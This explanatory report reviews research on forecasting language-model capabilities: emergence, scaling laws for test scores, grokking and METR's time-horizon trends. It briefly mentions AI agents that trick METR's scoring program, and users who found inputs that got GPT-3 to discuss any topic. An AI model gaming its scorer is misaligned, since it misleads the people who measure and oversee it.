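Hindsight Neglect, the task on which GPT-4 reversed the trend, shows a different difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt starts with example bets in which every good bet won and every bad one lost, then asks about a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. The examples are correct but misleading, because a model can get them all right by looking only at the outcome. A good record of past scores on the task did not help predict GPT-4's score. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for more capabilities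 before large training runs, and hoped that other developers would adopt the same goal.

### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, had already made this contrast into a general thesis in 2022. Large models, they argued, combine a highly predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. They compared the two to the average temperature of a season and the weather on a given day. They gave three examples:

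- **Adding three-digit numbers.** Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.
- **Answering MMLU questions.** Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.
- **Writing programs.** A series of Google models had improved very little over two factors of ten in size. The share of programs that worked then went from 6% to 13% when the number of weights doubled from 68 to 138 billion.

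The first two examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the models are so far apart in size. Nobody tested models between 13 and 175 billion weights, so scores may have risen steadily across that range. Researchers have disputed whether such jumps are real or result from the way they score the models, with papers led by Jason Wei in 2022 and Rylan Schaeffer in 2023 on opposite sides. The distinction would have made little practical difference to a forecaster in 2020, because every small model scored under 1%, which gave no sign that a larger one would reach 80%.

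Ganguli and colleagues also worried about abilities that nobody would think to measure. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 to tell adventure stories, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. In their own experiment, the researchers asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. They thought nobody should use a language model for this, and chose the task to show how a harmful ability can emerge without anyone looking for it.

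### Whether a task's last gain predicts its next

In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, Alyssa Vance (2022) found that the gain on a task from one language model to the next was little help in predicting the gain that followed. She was testing the idea that if some tasks are easy for models and others hard, a task that improved a lot once should improve a lot again. Using published scores for PaLM, a Google model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, she compared each task's gain from the first version to the second with its gain from the second to the third. The earlier gains accounted for 4% of the variation in the later ones (R² = 0.04). She also found no useful correlation for Gopher, for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla, or for the subjects in MMLU.

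Readers objected that the scores were too noisy to show anything. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a model's score can easily be off by five points by chance. The writer Gwern argued that comparing one set of models gives only a single observation, however many tasks the comparison is divided into. Gains in percentage points are also misleading, because going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%.

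Vance replied that noise should have produced a negative correlation. If a task's scores on three successive models are x, y and z, the two gains are y − x and z − y. When y is high by chance, the first gain looks larger and the second smaller, so pure noise gives a correlation of −0.5. She found a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models, which scored close to chance, but not among the larger ones.

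This is a good reply to the claim that the scores are only noise, but it doesn't show that progress on a task is unpredictable. Suppose each task has its own true gain, the same at both steps. The covariance of the two measured gains is then the variance of the true gains minus the variance of the noise in one score. If these variances are about equal, the correlation is near zero even though the tasks differ. One reader made the same point without the algebra. Vance thought it unlikely that the effects would cancel every time, but her comparisons shared many of the same models and tasks, so they were not independent trials.

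The shape of the curves is another possible explanation. Suppose a task's score follows an S-curve, and successive models get 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The gains are 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. A gain of 38 is followed once by another 38 and once by 10, so the last gain is a poor guide to the next even on a perfectly regular curve. Vance tried to correct for this by converting the Gopher scores to log-odds, which straightens an S-curve, and still found no correlation. One reader thought the PaLM scores did show a positive correlation after the same conversion. Vance's test is good evidence against forecasting a task from its last two gains, but weaker evidence against fitting a curve through many models.

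Combining the results of many tests helps in predicting larger models from smaller ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of about 100 public models instead of training their own. A few underlying dimensions of ability accounted for the models' performance, and families of models differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into ability. When the researchers used these dimensions in place of raw compute, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves that could be predicted from small models. The researchers could also use simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 and similar models did as agents.

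This is compatible with Vance's result, because a model's general level can be predictable while the difference between that level and its score on one task remains hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later noted the same pattern in a study of dozens of benchmarks, which found clearer trends in the aggregate than in the individual tasks. An accurate forecast of the average is therefore only partly reassuring to someone worried about a particular dangerous capability.

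### From loss to a test score

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to know where the predictability goes. They took multiple-choice tests, which ought to be the easy case, and followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

1. Start with the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
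3. Divide by the total probability of the answers on offer, so that the options add up to one.
4. Give the model a point if the correct answer has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise.

They did this for five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and measured how strongly each question's result correlated with training compute at every step. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step doesn't change the rankings, so rank correlations stay the same. That share fell to about 40% after the third step and fell further after the fourth.

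Multiple-choice scores become harder to predict once they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. It scores a point if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, at 0.2 per wrong answer, but scores nothing if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them. A forecaster who predicts the 0.4 exactly therefore still doesn't know the result. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for the same probability on the correct answer, the probability on wrong ones could vary by several factors of ten. These variations don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change the score or leave it unchanged.

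They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer as well, though they did not establish that this would work. Their finding explains how the same models can produce a good forecast of loss and a bad forecast of scores, because loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. Among the other 28, some scores fell as the loss improved, some rose and then fell, some showed no trend or too much noise, and some stayed flat before a sudden rise. The count depends on their choice of curve, a straight line after a simple transformation. A forecaster using a more flexible curve might do better but would risk fitting the noise.

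More worryingly, the pattern could change with small differences in method. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean law in another. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models' losses were too similar. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

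### Better forecasts of scores

Newer work is more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−log(Q) = A/C<sup>α</sup>

Q is the accuracy, which the Apple team rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The formula is close to OpenAI's for coding problems, and it can produce an S-curve. The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs on twelve benchmarks and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times the compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

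In a separate comparison, this direct method was off by 1.5 points on average, while methods that first predict a loss and then convert it to accuracy were off by more than 4. The researchers attribute the larger error to first-stage errors growing in the second stage. So part of the unreliability in earlier work came from the forecasting method rather than the models.

These forecasts have important limits. At recent rates of growth, compute increases by a factor of 6.7 in little more than a year. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, so they could not make a forecast until models showed some ability. Their models trained only on general web text stayed near chance at code and mathematics. A forecast from one mixture of training data therefore does not carry over to another, and a developer who adds more biology or security material may invalidate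 an old curve.

Tests in which the model writes an answer raise further problems. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia family, whose developers published many intermediate versions, on 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems from MATH. They measured the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed. They then held out the result for the model trained with the most compute and predicted it from models trained with less.

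Compute-based forecasts of success with one attempt or a hundred became reliable only when the best of the lower-compute models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, that model needed about a thirtieth. The researchers also tried predicting success from the probability a model gave to a correct written solution. That relationship held steady when they fitted it to models with up to 100,000 times less compute, but its forecasts of the largest model were about as accurate as the compute-based ones.

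*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea that a model unable to finish a problem may still recognise the right next step. The researchers gave models solutions written by experts, which in these experiments were stronger AI models, and recorded 80 statistics about how well each model predicted the text. These included how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five predictions and how uncertain the model was at each point.

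They ranked 18 models on six hard reasoning tests using a combination of these statistics, which they fitted on four tests and checked on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 means the same order. Ranking by ordinary loss on web text gave only 0.36. During training runs, their statistics also roughly halved the error in predicting accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute. But the best single statistic reached only 0.54, so the good ranking depended on having scores from other tests to fit the combination. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best model at a task is good enough to be dangerous.

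### When every small model scores zero

All these methods need some sign of ability in the small models' scores, which may be absent for the most worrying capabilities. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) create such a sign by making the test gradually easier, for instance by showing the model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths. Models that score almost nothing on the real test begin to succeed with enough help, and larger models need less of it.

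The researchers fit one S-shaped surface to accuracy as a function of both compute and help. In its simplest form it is

accuracy = σ(β<sub>1</sub>·log C + β<sub>2</sub>·H + β<sub>3</sub>)

where H is the amount of help and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into one between zero and one. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Scores with help supply the slope that the scores without help are too low to reveal. To forecast a larger model on the real test, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero.

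One forecast used models trained with at most 10<sup>20</sup> operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times more. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. A standard fit to the same small models was 13 points too low. For the more accurate forecast, a stronger model with access to the solution helped the small models by influencing each token. Giving hints instead reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across three benchmarks and several model families, which included post-trained models.

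This method weakens one of the arguments from theory. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest where earlier models all fail, but this method forecasts success from models that almost always fail. van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that it could help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities. For example, developers could start an agent partway through a successful attack on a test network and see how much of the attack had to be done for it before it could finish the rest.

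They have not tried this on safety tests, though, and their results so far are for mathematics problems and questions with checkable answers. Only one of the five families was a proper series built on one training recipe. In that series, the average error was 3.3 points with repeated training runs, but 10.2 points with only the original run at each size. The method also requires a test and a correct solution to draw the hints from, so it can't be used for a capability that nobody has thought of.

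### What changes after pre-training

Most of these forecasts concern models fresh from pre-training, but the public uses models that have also gone through post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score a developer can expect after post-training from a given amount of pre-training compute. They gathered results for about 5,000 existing models and tested about 2,000 more. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile, the score that only the best 2% of models with that much compute exceed. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, this "capability boundary" was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

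Pre-trained models were already close to this boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, as one would expect if post-training adds little knowledge. They were far below it on mathematics and instruction following. Scores from the pre-trained models alone would therefore have predicted their successors' knowledge fairly well but their reasoning poorly.

Zhang and colleagues then checked how well the curves held up over time by fitting them to models from one period and testing them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the boundary stayed within about 2 percentage points of the expected share. This suggests that the curves are fairly stable, but it is weaker evidence about larger models, because the researchers compared old and new models only over the range of compute that both covered. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so a developer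 who relied on the curve from the first half of 2024 would have underestimated what the best new models could do with the same pre-training compute a few months later.

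## Whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow

Test scores are hardest to forecast when every small model does no better than guessing and a larger one does well. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call these abilities emergent and argue that nobody could have predicted them just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

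### Flat curves that turn upward

Wei and colleagues plotted published scores against training compute for five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. In most tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new problem. On eight tasks, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, scores stayed near chance as compute grew, then rose well above it. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the rise began at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for GPT-3 and 10<sup>23</sup> for LaMDA. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, only the largest Gopher model beat chance, by more than 20 points.

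Some techniques also helped only larger models. Prompting a model to reason step by step improved its performance on mathematics problems only if it had been trained with more than roughly 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Training on written instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer perform worse, but it improved much larger ones. Anyone who had tried these techniques only on small models would have had good reason to drop them.

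Even a model's developers can misjudge why its performance on a task doesn't improve with size. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers thought the design of the network or the training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different design. PaLM later did better than guessing without that change, using about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3.

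The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in the BIG-Bench collection, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models with more than twice as many weights did not. Following instructions at first seemed to require 68 billion weights, but another group soon achieved it with 11 billion. The compute at which an ability first appeared therefore gives forecasters only an upper limit on what later models will need.

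### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The chance of getting the whole task right is then p<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of mistakes |
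|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The score on the whole task, p<sup>10</sup>, has a slope of 10p<sup>9</sup>, so raising p by one percentage point adds only 0.02 points to the score when p is near 0.5, but almost 4 points when p is near 0.9.

To connect this to scaling laws, the researchers assume that the loss per token, L, falls as a power of model size. The chance of getting one token right is e<sup>−L</sup>, so the chance of getting n tokens right is about e<sup>−nL</sup>. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, it might go from 0.8 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The score on a ten-token answer would then rise from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. A 20-token answer would need a model ten times larger to reach each of these scores. A forecaster could use the formula to work out how much a longer answer delays the rise.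 The formula is only approximate because, as the researchers acknowledge, real errors are not independent.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from no points to full marks. The Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, changes only from 0.26 to 0.24. Short tests also hide early progress. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts scores zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

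Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in ways that could have disproved it, using the GPT-3 family's answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. They first rescored the answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens you would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. The jumps disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with model size. They then generated more test problems and found that every model beat chance even when only entirely correct answers counted. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

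Their evidence from BIG-Bench is more mixed. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps, and two accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a hand-labelled list. One gives a point for ranking the right option first, and the other for matching the right answer exactly. The 92% is weaker evidence if BIG-Bench uses these two metrics more than most others. A better test changed the metric but kept the tasks and models the same. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score.

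"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also showed that jumps could be created on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. As small networks that compressed and rebuilt photographs were made larger, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved steadily with size on single characters, but abruptly when they had to get several right in a row.

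The paper accepts that large models may have some emergent abilities and says only that some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric.

### What a smoother score is good for

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. They did not think this explained the jumps in scores or let anyone predict where the jumps would occur.

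People who use a model usually care about whole tasks. A program with one wrong line may not run, and an attack that fails at the last step may gain the attacker nothing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) similarly point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters for policy may be discontinuous. If the share of attacks a model completes rises from 11% to 90%, the danger has grown sharply, even if its reliability at each step rose only from 0.80 to 0.99.

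The danger can grow more gradually if the attacker can try again. With an 11% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. Even with p at 0.50, a thousand attempts give about 62%. If failure has little consequence for the attacker and success is easy to recognise, a model may be useful well before it does well on a test that allows one attempt. If a single failure would alert the defenders, the one-attempt score is a better guide to the danger.

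A smoother metric helps a forecaster only if someone chooses it before seeing the results. Schaeffer and colleagues applied edit distance to tasks already known to show jumps. A model can also improve on such a metric without getting closer to the ability itself. In arithmetic, for example, it might get more digits right by learning how long the answers are, without learning to carry. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval is better evidence that smooth metrics can help, because the company registered the forecast in advance.

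Even with the right metric, small errors in forecasting the success rate on each step become large errors for the whole task. A forecaster who expects a model to complete each step between 92% and 98% of the time can predict only that it will complete a ten-step task between 43% and 82% of the time.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

Some jumps remain under continuous metrics. Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct answers on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares models by pre-training loss instead of size. Models with the same data and network design performed about equally well at the same loss, whatever their size. On certain tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below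 a threshold, even under continuous metrics. Researchers could use a scaling law to estimate when a model would reach a known threshold, but they usually learn the threshold from a model that has already passed it.

Chance may explain other jumps. Two training runs with the same design and data can turn out differently if they start from different random weights. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks the results of such runs fall into two groups, with few in between. Suppose every run scores either 25% or 90%, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% to 50% to 90% as models grow. The average score then rises steadily, from about 32% to 58% to 84%. But a developer who trains one model at each size might see 25%, 25% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appeared at the third size.

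This matters most for the largest models, which are too expensive to train repeatedly. Researchers can estimate the odds of success from many small runs, but they can't tell whether the next large run will succeed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 14 to 410 million weights. Individual abilities appeared abruptly, at points in training that depended on the starting weights, and larger models acquired them earlier and more often.

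Schaeffer and colleagues are therefore right about some of the best-known cases, especially arithmetic, but the choice of metric can't explain every jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, comes to the same view and adds that researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

### Many small jumps in a smooth average

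A smooth loss curve does not show that a model learns each skill smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the researchers suppose that a model learns separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. It either has a given unit or lacks it. Some units help with far more of the training text than others, and the model learns the most useful first. If the k-th unit helps on a share of tokens proportional to k<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, a model with n units has a loss of about

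L<sub>n</sub> = a + B·n<sup>−α</sup>

where a is the loss on tokens whose unit the model has learned, and B is a constant. This is a smooth power law, although every unit arrives all at once.

Suppose α is 1, so the k-th skill is needed on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k². The first skill then covers 61% of tokens, the second 15%, the third 7% and the fourth 4%. Let the loss be 0 on tokens whose skill the model has learned and 1 on all others. The average loss is 0.39 after one skill, 0.24 after two, 0.13 after four, 0.07 after eight and 0.04 after sixteen. It falls by nearly half each time the number of skills doubles, and the individual steps become harder to see. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the average by only 0.00006.

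Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. They trained networks on 500 puzzles. In each one, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits (zeros or ones) in a long string was odd or even. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. The average loss fell smoothly with model size and data, but on each puzzle, networks failed below roughly a certain scale and succeeded above it.

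The pattern was less clear in real language, which the researchers tested on about 10 million tokens with models from the Pythia family. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. They say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns comes in discrete units, and they admit that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run per size. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a related model in which networks learn many units gradually and in parallel, so the same kind of average can arise without strict jumps.

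The quantization model suggests that a complex ability would look sudden when a task requires all of many skills, because a language model would succeed only after learning the last one. If each skill helps a little on its own, performance will rise gradually, as long as language models learn the skills at widely separated sizes.

The model can also be used to forecast when a language model will learn a skill, by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and helps on one token in 100 million, a language model should learn it after about 100 billion tokens. But nobody knows these numbers for most abilities, and developers change them whenever they deliberately add training material for a skill.

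### Sudden changes during training

The clearest jumps occur within a single training run. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe how Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, which works like addition on a clock face. The networks soon got every training example right but were still guessing on problems they had not seen. After much more of the same training, they abruptly began to get the new problems right too. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

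Later work found gradual progress inside the network before the jump. One such network solved the problems using waves of five particular frequencies, and researchers could track this method's development by testing how well the network did with only those frequencies kept. Slides from a Stanford reading group (2026) describe three stages in which the network memorises the examples, then smoothly builds the general method, and finally clears away what it memorised. Its performance on new problems jumps only in the last stage. A researcher who knew what to look for inside the network could therefore have seen the jump coming while test scores still showed no sign of it.

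Hong and Hong trained a language model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and looked for sudden changes. At one point in training, its output shifted from fragments to recognisable words, though the loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is weak evidence of an internal jump, because a word is correct only if all its letters are, so steady gains in spelling could produce part of the effect.

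Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether such changes can be predicted during training. He studied a simple form of copying, in which the first token of an earlier pair appears again and the model predicts the second. Before models can do this, they usually develop an attention head (a component that picks out relevant earlier tokens) that attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. The copying ability appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. Tracking the attention head gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the run, while the best warning from the training loss came only 50 steps ahead.

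Howe then fixed his forecasting rule and applied it to 20 new runs, ten with a wider network and ten with a different artificial language. The ability arrived within the predicted interval in 19 of them. Other tests showed how fragile such warnings can be:

- When he changed the learning rate or the batch size (the number of examples per step), the gap between warning and ability grew up to 2.3 times. A rule based on the proportion of time elapsed worked better than a fixed number of steps.
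- In a language where the early component was useful for something else, it appeared in all ten runs in which Howe had made copying impossible to learn. Requiring a second sign as well removed these false alarms.
- An indicator for grokking that required no knowledge of the correct answers looked excellent at first but failed when he tested it on new runs.

Some of this carries over to larger models. Howe found that the same early component appeared before copying in three public families of language models. In the Pythia models he tested, copying appeared abruptly at about 2 billion of roughly 300 billion training tokens. But copying is a simple skill with a known mechanism. Grokking experiments also repeat a tiny set of examples many times, whereas developers train large models on most text only once or a few times. These studies are good evidence that neural networks can change suddenly,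 but weak evidence that a complex ability such as computer hacking will appear all at once. Researchers also don't know which internal components to monitor for early signs of such an ability.

### Fine-tuning small models to see an ability early

Snell and colleagues tried to predict an ability without knowing how it works inside the model. They used fine-tuning, or further training on examples of one task. A small model that fails when given only a few examples in its prompt may succeed after fine-tuning, and the more examples it trains on, the weaker the original model can be. They measured how much stronger the original model had to be as they reduced the number of examples, then extrapolated to the handful that fit in a prompt.

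They described the score of a model with pre-training loss L as

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, and then rises in a straight line with slope A. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k·(log D)<sup>α</sup> + C

The researchers fitted both formulas to versions of one model with 3 billion weights, saved at different points in its training. They tested the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four benchmarks, the predicted value of E was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the more advanced versions of the small model to see how early the method would still have worked.

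| Benchmark | How much more compute the first successful model used |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, these figures correspond to about five to eleven months of warning. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast reached much further ahead, but it covered only problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve.

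A harder test used APPS, a set of programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored at most 0.16%. The researchers predicted that models trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). The largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, so checking the forecast would take a much larger model trained on the same data. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 below the 70-billion-weight model's loss, which suggests that an error of 0.1 in loss could matter a great deal at this scale.

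Snell and colleagues also tested the method on two series of models trained on different text, and it correctly predicted which series would start to beat chance on MMLU at a higher loss. Hinted scaling laws have since been used to predict performance on GSM8K much further in advance.

Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up a change that would otherwise happen later in pre-training, or it may bring out an ability that the small model already has. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills in a single task.

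## Trends in measured capability over time

Scaling experiments can show how much compute an ability will require, but people preparing for that ability need to know when it will arrive. One way to estimate the date is to plot the best models' scores by release date and extend the line. Most benchmarks are poorly suited to this because models soon approach 100%, and because a rise from 44% to 67.5% on MMLU has no clear meaning outside the test. METR's time horizon avoids both problems, at least for a while, by expressing ability in hours of human work.

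### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure in words. Two statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the mathematics. The steps are:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, each with a program that checks the result. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228.
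2. It pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task's human time is two hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings and used an expert's figure.
3. It runs each AI six times on every task, with tools and a program that lets it take many actions in a row. Reviewers then look for runs in which the AI tricked the scoring program.
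4. It fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the task's human time.
5. It reads off the human time at which that chance is 50%. This is the AI's time horizon.
6. It plots the horizons of many models against their release dates.

The curve in step 4 is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log<sub>2</sub>(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how fast success falls each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup> minutes.

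Suppose α is 4.2 and β is 0.6. The horizon at 50% reliability is then 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128 minutes. The model succeeds 77% of the time on tasks of 32 minutes and 23% of the time on tasks of eight and a half hours. At 80% reliability, the horizon is only about 26 minutes, so the choice of reliability level alone changes the horizon fivefold.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83%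 of cases, an AI's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An attacker who tries again will therefore gain less than a calculation that assumes independent attempts would suggest.

METR measures tasks by how long they take people who are new to them. It compares two hours on its scale to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

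### From seven months to under four

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Exponential growth fitted the data much better than linear growth, and better than hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity on a definite date.

The rate then turned out to depend on which years and which tasks one uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced some flawed tasks, added 73 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. It gives these doubling times:

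| Models released | With the 2025 tasks | With the January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly tests the new tasks, because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, even though the models were mostly the same. Estimated horizons fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR concludes that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so produce a slightly different trend.

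The speed-up does not depend entirely on the new tasks. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had already estimated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

METR published its next large update, by Kinniment and colleagues, on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, lies between METR's January estimates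 for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not by itself evidence that growth sped up again during 2026.

The difference between seven months and 3.6 is large once it compounds. A horizon of H hours that doubles every d months becomes H·2<sup>m/d</sup> after m months. Starting from five hours:

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
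| 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours | in about 5 years |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 508 hours | in about 2 years 7 months |

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

Timing people on long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. METR typically has about four attempts at each task, so a 40-hour task would take 160 hours, and thirty such tasks would take more than two person-years. Some of that work would produce no usable times, because METR averages only the successful attempts. In the January collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

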